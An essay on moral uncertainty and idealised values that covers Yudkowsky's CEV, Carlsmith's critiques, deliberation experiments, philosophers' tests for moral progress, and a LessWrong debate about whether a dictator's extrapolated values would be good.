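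*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on what people can be morally uncertain about if there are no objective moral truths, divides a procedure for reflection into an environment, meaning the options a person has, such as which books or advisers she can consult, and a strategy, meaning how she uses them. A careful strategy could reduce path dependence. For example, several copies of the student could hear the lectures in different orders, and she could accept only the conclusions that most of them reached. But on some questions the copies would split evenly, and she would have to decide without their help.

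Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same 2008 discussion, asked why anyone should expect values that evolution had assembled haphazardly to cohere. Yudkowsky answered that an AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere and not where they don't. This is a sensible rule for a cautious AI, but it doesn't fix the definition of "right". If a person could reflect and end up either approving or disapproving of killing the old, depending on which lecture they heard first, the definition doesn't settle whether killing them is right for that person.

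Yudkowsky had reasons to hope for agreement. In *The Meaning of Right* he says that if three people find a pie, all three will think of giving each person a third, because human minds have much in common. He allows that a psychopath might insist on the whole pie, and that no argument would move a mind that wanted only to make paperclips. The example shows that people share some ideas about fairness, but not that they would rank fairness the same way against loyalty or need, which is what people usually disagree about.

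### Wei Dai and the next Cultural Revolution

About a decade later, Wei Dai wrote that he had become more pessimistic about what societies would do with time to think. He had hoped that if humanity agreed to delay building very powerful AI, people could spend centuries or even millennia working out what they value, in what some writers call the long reflection. He admitted that he had pictured philosophers gradually making progress and eventually converging on the truth. Studying recent political change in the United States had persuaded him that moral change often comes from unstable social dynamics that nobody understands well.

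Wei Dai's father had lived through China's Cultural Revolution and used to tell him to watch for the next one. Wei Dai had thought it crazy to worry about this in the West, but he no longer did. He suspected that people compete to display whichever virtue their group rewards, and that past some point the competition gets out of control. He recommended the work of the economist Timur Kuran, who studies how people hide their real opinions under social pressure. If many people do this, a society may seem to agree on moral questions when its members are only afraid of one another.

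An example published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 shows how unpredictable such processes can be. In a version adapted to a crowd of 100 people who might denounce a teacher, one person will do it unprompted, another will do it once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. Everyone ends up joining in. But if the person who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, the first person denounces the teacher and nobody follows. An observer who had measured everyone's attitudes would have found the two crowds almost identical.

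Another commenter replied that long-term trends are easier to predict. As societies have become richer, they have tended to turn against slavery, torture and racism, and episodes like the Cultural Revolution have passed. Wei Dai pointed out that Russia and China had adopted communism while they were very poor, and thought that nobody could have predicted which virtues people would compete over. He also argued that, whoever is right about the trend, a society might build a powerful AI during such an episode, even one lasting only ten years, and permanently give it the values of the moment.

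That last point seems the strongest, because people can recover from a temporary mistake only if they have done nothing irreversible in the meantime. The evidence from trends is also weaker than it looks, because people who now judge that values have improved over two centuries are using the values those centuries produced. Armstrong 7 would presumably also say that the seven Armstrongs had improved steadily. But the commenter could reply that many people who once had no say, including the enslaved, wanted these changes before they happened, which isn't true of anything Armstrong 7 proposes.

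### Carlsmith's objections to idealised values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about ethics had long been idealising subjectivism, the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. In a 2021 essay, he explained why he had come to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. His main complaints were what he called circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

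Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, but when asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith knows he would agree if he went through the same process, but he does not know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

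He also gives a more ordinary example. Suppose you are an altruist, and you learn that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You could regard it as brainwashing or as a more compelling vision of life, and if you read it you would take the second view. One possible test counts persuasion as illegitimate if it would have worked whatever the message, as hypnosis might. But people also come to love whichever town they grow up in, and nobody thinks this makes their love illegitimate. The test would not exclude the novel anyway if the novel works only because of what it says.

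A subjectivist therefore has to say which processes count. Carlsmith considers choosing them without relying on anybody's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. But if present knowledge cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake, it is hard to see how complete knowledge could. Part of what Carlsmith means by indeterminacy is that two versions of the same person might know everything and still disagree about how much weight to give a simple theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

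The subjectivist could instead use the process of reflection that the person actually prefers. But people are often as undecided about how to reflect as about anything else. The approach also treats their preferences about reflection as infallible, although these can be mistaken too. Some people would choose a process that locks in their present beliefs before they learn that those beliefs are false. And if a woman wants her rival to fail but wishes she did not want this, both desires are hers, and it is not obvious why the second should take priority.

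Telling her to use the process she would choose if she were idealised doesn't settle which process to use. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that is arguing about voting systems to settle the matter by using the best one. Requiring that people approve of the process after going through it excludes very little. If someone brainwashed you into wanting nothing but paperclips, you might well be glad of the brainwashing afterwards. Adding supervisors doesn't help either. If ten copies of you check each step for a thousand years, you can always ask why not a hundred copies and a billion years.

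Passivity is the least familiar of the three complaints. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. What she should do is now whatever she would do in exactly this position. But she is waiting to find out what she should do before she acts, so predicting herself will never give her an answer, and at some point she has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that no imagined self can do this for them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self, along with the parts of himself that would have produced it.

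On Carlsmith's view, the citizens of the invented country could learn that they would come to approve of killing everyone at seventy-five and still refuse to be bound by the forecast. The view doesn't tell them whether they should refuse. A slaveholder who learned that he would become an abolitionist could reject his idealised self in the same way, and the view gives no general reason to think he would be mistaken. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such choices could avoid being arbitrary. His essay is more convincing as an argument against automatically obeying an idealised self than as advice on when to listen to one.

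He is still confident that hardly any plausible version of his idealised self would want to eat bricks or torture cats, however much they disagreed about other things. He also suggests treating idealised selves as advisers and trusting them less the more alien they are. On that advice, a forecast that the citizens would approve of the killings after a month of well-informed discussion should worry them more than a forecast that a mind the size of a galaxy would approve.

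### Whether human beings would agree

In his January 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applied the problem to disagreement between people. Yudkowsky and others had argued that an AI with slightly wrong values could produce a future with almost nothing good in it. Carlsmith asked why the same argument doesn't apply to other human beings. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody had shown that this is enough to make their values agree after unlimited reflection and with unlimited power. He thought it quite possible that most people's idealised selves would seem as alien to one another as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

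The argument relies on the fact that two standards can lead to the same choices in ordinary cases and different choices in extreme ones. Suppose one friend thinks only pleasure matters, and another also cares about real relationships and achievements. Both want to cure malaria, and they give to the same hospital. But if they could redesign a galaxy, the first might fill it with minds that feel constant bliss and do nothing else, and the second might find this about as bad as an empty galaxy.

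*The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, part of a discussion on LessWrong, warns against inferring too much from present disagreement, since people who disagree now may still agree later. Its example is a Catholic and a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure, who have completely different ideas of the best possible world. If Catholicism is false, a Catholic who kept learning and thinking would eventually stop believing it, and might then find the utilitarian's future acceptable. The general point is sound, but the example is less persuasive, because a Catholic could equally say that the utilitarian would convert. Correcting false beliefs also would not settle the dispute between the two friends, who could agree on every fact.

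Another reply is that reflection could end in many different places, but that this doesn't matter much. A later contributor to the 2008 thread described an AI that runs a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who live together comfortably and discuss what to do with the universe until a large majority agree. Slightly different versions of this arrangement might lead to very different futures, but the contributor would still have been happy to pick one at random. In a later discussion, someone else remarked that people would love many possible worlds, compared with how they live now, and that any of these would do.

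This reply seems right but incomplete. A couple may be unable to say which of twenty pleasant towns is the best place to live, yet be happy in any of them. Similarly, disagreement between the copies would be no reason to distrust them all. But the reply assumes that the end points are mostly good, which Armstrong doubted. If one version in twenty ended with a plan like Armstrong 7's, picking a version at random would carry a 5% risk of ending all life. Relying on this reply therefore requires evidence about how bad the worst end points are, as well as how varied the end points are.

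### What happens when real people deliberate

Nobody can run the sequence of seven Armstrongs, but researchers have measured how people's opinions change when they discuss political and moral questions. The effects vary greatly with the setting.

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought 63 people in Colorado together in ten small groups. Half the groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and half from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, and the researchers screened participants to make sure they fitted their city's reputation. Each person privately recorded their opinions on a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups then discussed each subject and tried to agree, and afterwards everyone privately recorded their opinions again.

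The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. On a ten-point scale, average support for the treaty fell from about 5 to about 3 in Colorado Springs and rose slightly in Boulder, where it was already above 9. Discussion also made members of the same group more alike, removing some of the disagreement that might have slowed them down. Everyone gave their final opinion in private, which makes it less likely that they were only pretending to agree. But the study was small, the discussions were short, and the groups had no moderator or balanced information.

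*America in One Room*, an event near Dallas in September 2019, differed in nearly all these respects. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who had developed this kind of event, and his colleagues brought together a nationally representative sample of 523 registered voters. The voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They read briefing papers with arguments on each side, talked in small mixed groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions without attending.

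Before the event, Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about 26 of the proposals. By the end, they had moved closer together on 22 of them. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. A year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they said they had voted.

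The two studies suggest that discussion can push people apart or bring them together, depending on how it is organised. They don't show which feature made the difference, because the Dallas groups were more mixed and also had moderators, better information and more time. A Finnish experiment that Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä published in 2015 separates some of these features. They assigned about 200 people to discuss immigration in either mixed or like-minded groups, and gave all the groups moderators and background information. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people who had been hostile to immigration became less so even when they talked only to one another. Good rules for discussion may therefore matter more than including people who disagree.

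These results make path dependence a practical concern as well as a philosophical one. Anyone who predicts what citizens would approve of "after discussion" has to say what kind of discussion they mean. The results don't show that the voters who met near Dallas ended with better opinions than the groups in Colorado. People can converge on a mistake, and the organisers of *America in One Room* chose the briefing papers and the experts.

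These studies measured opinions, and people may change what they say without changing what they do. In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer also looked at behaviour. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and attended a fifty-minute discussion, with an optional video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

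The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among larger purchases (at least $4.99), the share that included meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The researchers also tried to measure the effect with meal vouchers, but too few students used them to show anything.

The same researchers then ran a similar study with 730 students. The share who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it. Among the 113 students whose receipts they could obtain, the proportion of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it stayed the same among students who had not taken the class. Other researchers ran a randomised trial at Occidental College in Los Angeles, where students who heard a single talk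 about the effects of meat on health and the climate ate less meat for at least three years. The talk gave practical reasons more than moral ones, so the trial does not show that the effect of a moral argument would have lasted as long.

So a short course of reading and discussion can change what some people think is wrong and, a little, what they buy, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection affects conduct. But the instructors chose the reading, which defended vegetarianism, and Singer has been the best-known philosophical critic of meat-eating since the 1970s. Another instructor could have assigned a persuasive defence of eating meat, and nobody has tested whether students who read both articles would reach the same conclusion whichever they read first.

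## Tests that separate moral progress from moral disaster, from 2014

Researchers can randomly assign students to a class on the ethics of eating meat, but they can't repeat the abolition of slavery as an experiment. Since 2014 several philosophers have proposed judging a change of values by how it came about. Their tests could also apply to forecasts. If citizens learn that they would come to approve of killing everyone who reaches seventy-five, they can ask who took part in the predicted discussion, who controlled it and how frightened the participants were.

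### Anderson on the bias of power

Elizabeth Anderson set out her approach in a 2014 lecture at the University of Kansas, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, and has returned to it several times. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how people can tell that a change in norms was progress without assuming that their own norms are right. She answers that if a society changed because it learned something, we have a reason to believe it improved. Societies can learn by reducing bias and by conducting "experiments in living", in which people try out a social arrangement and see whether they can live with it.

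She is most concerned about the bias that comes from power. People who make the rules and benefit from them tend to assume that everyone else accepts them. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview, she says that American slaveholders wrote at great length that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. But enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and no stream of free workers went south to become slaves.

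Anderson uses "contention" to mean complaints, demands and acts of resistance that disrupt the rules they oppose. Enslaved people contended by breaking tools or leaving the plantation without a pass, and abolitionists by organising petitions and boycotting sugar. She thinks disruption matters because powerful people can ignore criticism if their lives go on as usual. She compares contention to blinding in a medical trial, which prevents wishful thinking from affecting the results. Blinding makes the results more reliable but does not guarantee that they are true, and she makes the same limited claim for moral conclusions that have survived contention.

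Anderson's evidence includes Condorcet, who wanted women to have equal rights immediately but would have freed enslaved people over decades, to spare their owners sudden ruin. He acknowledged that both groups' rights were being violated, and Anderson concludes that he was biased. He may have thought that a slower plan was more likely to pass, as many Latin American governments later did, but enslaved people are unlikely to have proposed it themselves.

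*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines the systems of free labour that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery ended. Sugar exports from Jamaica fell after 1838, and planters called emancipation a failure. But many freed people had left the estates to farm for themselves, which was a success from their point of view. Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct their biases if everyone affected helps to design and interpret such experiments. She finds that in all three countries, freed people won more freedom by participating than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

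Critics have objected that she generalises from a single history, and that some groups cannot contend at all. Animals, infants and people not yet born have never organised a boycott, yet many countries have passed laws to protect them, so contention cannot be necessary for progress. Others can speak for these groups, but the Jacobins also claimed to speak for others, and these groups cannot contradict their advocates.

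Anderson's view also gives a reason to distrust forecasts of what people would conclude on reflection. She says that people often regret decisions they made carefully and with all the information they could get, so they should trust conclusions from imagined cases even less. A forecast of what the citizens would think is imagined deliberation too. The operators could reply that a good enough procedure would also predict what people learn from living with their decisions, but then it would have to forecast the experiment in living as well as the debate.

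### Buchanan and Powell on security

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell argue that moral concern for outsiders grows in some periods and shrinks in others because suspicion of outsiders depends on circumstances. People become hostile when they see signs that outsiders will attack them, infect them, compete with them for scarce resources or live off their work. People who feel safe from these dangers can extend their sympathy more widely. Similarly, some water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they detect predators while they are developing. Buchanan and Powell are replying to some writers on evolution who had argued that wider concern could never last, because natural selection made people loyal to their own group and suspicious of everyone else.

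On this theory, moral gains are easily lost to a war, an epidemic, or a politician who persuades people that a minority is dangerous or diseased. Buchanan and Powell count wider concern as only one kind of progress. Another is when people stop condemning harmless things, such as lending money at interest. But their theory suggests asking, about any change of values, whether people widened their concern while they were fairly secure or narrowed it while they were afraid.

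The theory explains behaviour, so it cannot show by itself that frightened people are wrong. During a real epidemic, a fearful person may judge the danger better than a relaxed one. But the theory does give a reason to be suspicious if the procedure predicts the citizens' approval of the killings only when it assumes a shortage of food or medicine.

### Kitcher's ideal discussion

Philip Kitcher, who like Anderson builds on John Dewey, compares ethics to medicine in *Moral Progress* (2021). Doctors can tell that they have made progress when they cure an illness, even without a picture of perfect health. Societies likewise make progress by solving moral problems. To find out whether something is a problem and what would solve it, Kitcher asks what people would accept in a discussion that included everyone affected and used the best available information. Participants would also have to be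 "mutually engaged", each trying to understand the others and wanting an outcome that all can live with. His main examples of progress are the end of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. He thinks such changes have mostly depended on long struggles and good luck, and that societies could learn to make them more deliberately.

Kitcher's test can detect a wrong that nobody complains about, because people who have learned to accept a low position might reject it in a better discussion. Historians can show that a real debate excluded women or relied on false statistics, but the better discussion is imaginary, so anyone who says what its participants would have concluded is making the same kind of forecast as the operators.

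Mutual engagement is also a thick idealisation. Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula could attend the discussion, but his objections would not count because he does not want an outcome that his victims can live with. This may not trouble Kitcher, who is advising people who already need to live together, not trying to derive morality from neutral premises. But someone who does not want an outcome that everyone can live with will not accept the verdict of a discussion that requires participants to want one.

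### Approval that power has produced

A government that controls schools, newspapers and prisons may win sincere support from people who have never heard anything else. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2013), an article on the British philosopher Bernard Williams, quotes his remark that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise". Williams had described what he called the critical theory test in his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) states the principle that people's acceptance of a justification for power should not be the product of that same power. *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* (Newey) explains that the test involves asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force.

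Occasionally the answer can be observed, as it was when people who had been through thought reform left China. Usually the force stays in place, so the answer has to be a guess.

The test also needs some limit, because all governments teach children to respect their government. Someone who learned at a state school that elections are a good way to choose a government has not been brainwashed just by being taught this. Bernard Williams therefore suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. The former pupil probably wouldn't, but this too is a prediction about a better-informed version of her. Aytac raises a different objection, that the test is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political standards from politics itself.

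### Huckleberry Finn, Himmler and the saints in heaven

Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, looks at people whose sympathies conflict with their principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience torments him because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says the man is white, and then despises himself for his weakness. Bennett points out that every reason Huck can think of favours betraying Jim, and that Huck has only a feeling on the other side.

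Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, resolved the conflict the other way. He told SS generals that it was glorious to have seen a thousand corpses lying together and remained decent. He wanted his men to keep their human feelings and kill anyway. Bennett believes Himmler suffered from this conflict, and cites his nausea and stomach convulsions. The evidence comes largely from Himmler's speeches and from his physician, and both men had reasons to make him sound tormented.

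Bennett thinks the morality of Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, was worse than Himmler's. Edwards taught that sinners deserve endless torture and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. He explained that they will feel no pity because they will know that God feels none. Edwards's saints know more than living people and, by his standards, are better than them, yet they approve of something that most living people find intolerable. A believer who shared his standards could not reject the saints' verdict on the grounds that they lacked knowledge or virtue.

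Bennett recommends checking principles against sympathy. The poet Wilfred Owen entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist after seeing how men died there. But Bennett refuses to give his sympathies "a blank cheque". A mother who keeps her frightened, sick child away from the doctor is acting on sympathy and may be harming the child. He also thinks soldiers who saw ghastly things while fighting the Nazis were right not to become pacifists.

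*Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal, highlights Bennett's view that when sympathy defeats morality, irrationality has also defeated reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly later gave a more flattering account, arguing that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, which is an excellent reason to help him even though Huck can't state it. If she is right, a feeling that nobody can justify may still be a response to something real, as Leon Kass claimed about repugnance. But Huck's feeling is concern for a particular person whom his principles would harm, and repugnance at cloning need not be.

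### The tests applied to four cases

The answers in the table are judgements from the historical record, and some of them are debatable. The column on abolition refers to Britain.

| Question | The Terror | Abolition | Eugenic sterilisation | Cultural Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the people who suffered press their claims? | No. Objecting could be a capital crime | A few could before 1807, and many more by 1831 | Barely. Carrie Buck had a hearing but no real defence | No. People accused as enemies had no fair way to reply |
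| Did people widen their concern while secure, or narrow it while afraid? | Narrowed it during war and revolt | Widened it, partly during a war | Narrowed it out of fear of a decline that was not happening | Narrowed it out of fear of hidden enemies |
| Would an inclusive, informed and engaged discussion probably have accepted it? | No | Yes, but not the payment to owners alone | No | Some of the ideals, but not the persecution |
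| Was approval independent of the power it justified? | No | Largely | Among most voters, but often not among inmates | No |
| Did sympathy for the people most at risk support it? | No | Yes | No | No |

The tests give the same result for the Terror, but the government's record in that period is mixed. The Convention was frightened and at war when it abolished slavery, and it widened its concern to the enslaved because it needed soldiers in Saint-Domingue. Buchanan and Powell can answer that the enslaved were not the people threatening France, but applying their theory then requires establishing who seems dangerous to whom, which is harder than establishing whether a country is at war.

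Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade does worse on Anderson's test than its reputation suggests. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that studies past campaigns for lessons about helping animals, says that enslaved people played only a limited part in the British movement up to then. It also says that fear of slave revolts did little to win the ban, and that opponents cited revolts more often than supporters did. On a strict reading of Anderson, people should therefore trust the 1807 Act less than the 1833 Act, which followed the great revolt in Jamaica, but hardly anyone does. Her test is better at explaining what was wrong with the 1833 Act, because Parliament did not ask the people it freed whether they should work unpaid for several more years or whether their owners should get all the compensation.

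Eugenics comes closest to passing Bernard Williams's test. Many American voters and scientists supported sterilisation without pressure from the officials who carried it out, and critics could publish freely. The test rules out the consent that inmates gave to get out of an institution, but not the general public's approval, because the public was approving of power over other people. Anderson's question about those who suffered is more useful. Kitcher's requirement of good information would have removed many of the arguments for sterilisation. But if Lazarus is right that the ranking of human worth outlived the bad biology, including disabled people in the discussion would have mattered at least as much.

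Anderson's test gives the right result for the Cultural Revolution only if it also requires that people can safely resist the protesters. Students with no formal power wrote posters against their superiors and brought the schools to a halt, which is contention from below if one looks only at the students and their teachers. But Mao had encouraged the students, the police had orders not to interfere, and the teachers could not answer back.

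### Limits of the historical evidence

Such a condition is easy to add when one already knows how the cases turned out. Suppose a test classifies each of the four cases as progress or disaster by tossing a coin. It has a one in sixteen chance of classifying all four correctly, and anyone who tries twenty such tests has about a 72% chance of finding at least one that does. The philosophers' tests deserve more trust than coin tosses because they have reasons behind them, but their success with slavery is weak evidence that they would work on a case nobody had in mind when designing them.

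American prohibition is such a case. In the 1870s women who could not vote gathered in saloons to pray and protest, often because drunken men beat their families or spent the housekeeping money. Their movement helped bring about the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Both the women's protest and the resistance of immigrant workers, who saw the ban as an attack on their customs, were contention from below. Anderson's test explains why both groups deserved a hearing, but it doesn't show which of them was right.

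The tests also rely on values that people hold partly because of the changes they are judging. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong about moral catastrophes, one reader said that people a century from now may condemn the society of 2025, but that no single point of view is the correct one for judging. Anderson partly answers this. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were content, and slaves refuted this on the slaveholders' own terms by escaping. It would be harder to answer someone who admitted that slaves were miserable but said that it didn't matter. He would see no bias in ignoring them, just as most people see none in ignoring what a burglar wants.

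Another problem is that events depend on much besides reflection. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains the timing of the British abolition campaign largely by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Philosophers and historians still dispute whether abolition was bound to happen eventually, a question Brown also discussed with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If a different war could have delayed the campaign for generations, British opinion in 1800 or 1850 is a poor guide to what the British would have concluded after careful thought.

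An online exchange about ancient Rome shows how people can confuse historical changes in values with changes that come from reflection. One participant said that Roman values were not stable under reflection, and compared a Rome that fixed its values permanently to a five-year-old who decides once and for all what to be when he grows up. Another replied that later Italians' different values do not prove this. If one country conquers another, the descendants of the conquered may hold the conquerors' values a century later, but this does not show what a citizen would have concluded before the conquest if he had thought about it. The first participant explained that they meant Rome's extrapolated values, which would differ from the values ancient Romans actually held. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone argued that any society that lasts long enough will probably regret having fixed its values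 permanently.

The point about conquest seems right, and it applies to changes within Rome too. The empire became Christian partly because emperors favoured the new religion and eventually outlawed sacrifices to the old gods. Individual Romans are better evidence of what reflection could do. Seneca urged masters to treat their slaves as fellow human beings, but he owned slaves himself. In about 380 Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slavery outright, arguing that nobody could put a price on someone made in the image of God. So a person could reason from beliefs available in the Roman world to a condemnation of slavery, though Seneca, who was hardly less thoughtful than Gregory, never did.

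### Evan Williams on unrecognised catastrophes

Present values may be badly wrong, so these doubts do not clearly favour keeping them until someone can prove that a change is an improvement. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that Western societies, and America in particular, are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if the harm is closer to death or slavery than to insult, it happens on a large scale, and many members of society share responsibility for it.

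Evan Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every society has had serious moral blind spots, though most of its members sincerely thought their values were sound. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and owned slaves. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained. Williams thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right, since its own parents did not get nearly everything right.

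His second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. People may be mistaken about abortion, animals, prisons, foreign poverty or the interests of future generations, and in several of these areas they could err in either direction, for example by punishing too harshly or too leniently. Suppose someone is 95% sure that each of fifteen practices is not catastrophic. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all fifteen are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. That leaves about a 54% chance that at least one of the practices is catastrophic.

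The result depends on how the possible errors are related. The chance of a catastrophe is only 5% if one underlying mistake would make all fifteen judgements wrong together, but 75% if at most one of them can be wrong. Evan Williams thinks his figure is conservative because the full list of possible catastrophes is much longer, some are likelier than 5%, and many exclude one another. He addresses the argument to moral realists and thinks that rejecting realism would avoid it. But rejecting realism is not enough for idealising subjectivists to avoid it, because they also believe that a whole society may be acting against what its members should value.

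A blog post reproduced on LessWrong, also titled *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, restates the argument. Its writer believes we already know of at least one catastrophe, the factory farming that supplies nearly all meat. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) extends the worry to societies that don't yet exist. It argues that a future that looks excellent in most respects could still lose most of its possible value through a single moral mistake.

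If these writers are right, giving present values a veto does harm. Evan Williams has in mind wrongs that seriously harm about a million people a year. If a procedure correctly identified one of these wrongs but people took ten years to accept the result, the delay would harm about ten million people. The victims would probably be people or animals to whom the present majority pays little attention, so the majority would feel little of the harm its caution caused.

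Evan Williams's argument is much less help in deciding which shocking verdict to accept. Someone who expects to find an error among fifteen beliefs may still be 95% sure of each one. A citizen can believe that her society is doing something monstrous and still be nearly certain that letting people live past seventy-five is not monstrous. Williams wants societies to treat moral inquiry as urgent, and to save resources and keep their policies flexible so that they can change quickly once they find the mistake. He does not recommend acting on unproven accusations. Flexibility is also a reason to be slow to do anything irreversible, since a government that wrongly refuses to start the killings can still start them later, but it cannot bring back anyone it has wrongly killed.

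## Would a cruel person's reflection end in cruelty? The dispute of 2023–2026

Anyone who would let an AI act on real people's extrapolated values has to say how many of them resemble the ideally coherent Caligula, a question that the philosophers who argued about this imaginary figure could leave open. In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, considered a living example in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. Habryka uses CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, to mean what one man would want, though one commenter objected that Yudkowsky reserved the term for the combined wishes of many people.

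Habryka thinks Putin has done terrible things. He asks what Putin would do if he had everything he wanted, faced no threat to his rule, and could learn any fact and make himself smarter and wiser. He claims that a future shaped by Putin's extrapolated values would probably be good, and far better than an empty universe or one shaped by the extrapolated values of a random animal or a present-day AI. He doesn't claim that all minds would agree under these conditions, and he allows that even humans might diverge radically. He is partly answering people who say America must build very powerful AI before China does, because otherwise the AI might serve Xi Jinping's values. Habryka would rather anyone won that race than have humanity lose control of the future altogether.

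### Whether power makes rulers cruel

Habryka relies on *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith explain rulers' behaviour by the number of supporters they need. A ruler who depends on a few generals and officials has to buy their loyalty and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. Habryka guesses that Putin takes no pleasure in faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. Putin probably enjoys admiration, but his admirers don't have to suffer to provide it. He also has friends, and presumably loves some people and wants them to do well.

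One of the book's examples only partly supports this argument. Leopold II reigned in Belgium alongside an elected parliament, and during his reign more men gained the vote and children gained some protection from factory work. He also owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908, where his agents took hostages and killed villagers to make the rest collect rubber. The same man behaved very differently under different institutions, as Habryka would expect. But Leopold hurt the Congolese because he wanted money and cared too little about them to go without it, not because he needed terror to keep his throne. Unlimited wealth would have removed his motive for hurting them without making him care about them.

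A commenter pointed out that Stalin and North Korea's Kim family became more brutal once nobody could check them. Stalin had beaten all his organised rivals by 1937, when he began a purge in which the police shot nearly 700,000 people in two years. Many historians think he sincerely feared treason in the coming war. If so, fear still drove him, but making him safe would not have stopped him unless he also believed he was safe.

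Habryka argues that people mostly reach the top through ability rather than wickedness, and he puts Putin at roughly the 90th percentile for evil. Another commenter replies that the relevant ability is stopping others from combining against you, which is hard to separate from suspicion and ruthlessness. Someone who has used cruelty as a means for decades may also come to value it for its own sake. Habryka expects reflection to undo such accidents, because people get bored and can imagine having lived differently.

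### Domination, hatred and hell

Thane Ruthenis, the first commenter to object, thinks that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, including the power to terrify them, and that some also like having a group they are allowed to be cruel to. A world designed to suit such people might contain victims who are made to suffer because others enjoy it.

Habryka doubts that these wishes would grow with the resources available. A tyrant might keep some people to terrorise and leave the rest of the universe alone. A man who hated Bob might torture him for ever, which Habryka agrees would be terrible, but the man would have no obvious reason to create trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka also suspects that victims designed to satisfy such wishes would not suffer. The ideal way to produce meat is to grow muscle cells without a conscious cow, and the ideal enemy to humiliate in battle might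 also lack consciousness.

A commenter noticed that Habryka applies this last argument only to bad outcomes. If a ruler would accept a hollow imitation of a frightened subject, he might also accept a hollow imitation of a happy one. His universe would then contain little suffering and little happiness. Habryka can avoid this conclusion only if people want others' real happiness more often than they want others' real misery. That is probably true of most people, since parents want their children to be happy and not merely to look happy. The commenters disagree about whether it is true of a cruel ruler.

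Another commenter thought Habryka's picture of hatred was too calculating. Someone obsessed with Bob, the commenter argued, may find that no amount of pain is enough, and start making copies of him once the original can suffer no more. Habryka answered that this sounds like a compulsion people would be glad to lose. The commenter agreed that some would, but said others would realise that Bob would suffer less if they stopped hating him, and so would arrange their reflection to protect the hatred. Unlike Yudkowsky's Fred, these people don't want to be free of their hatred, so the clause about becoming more the people they want to be would not help Bob.

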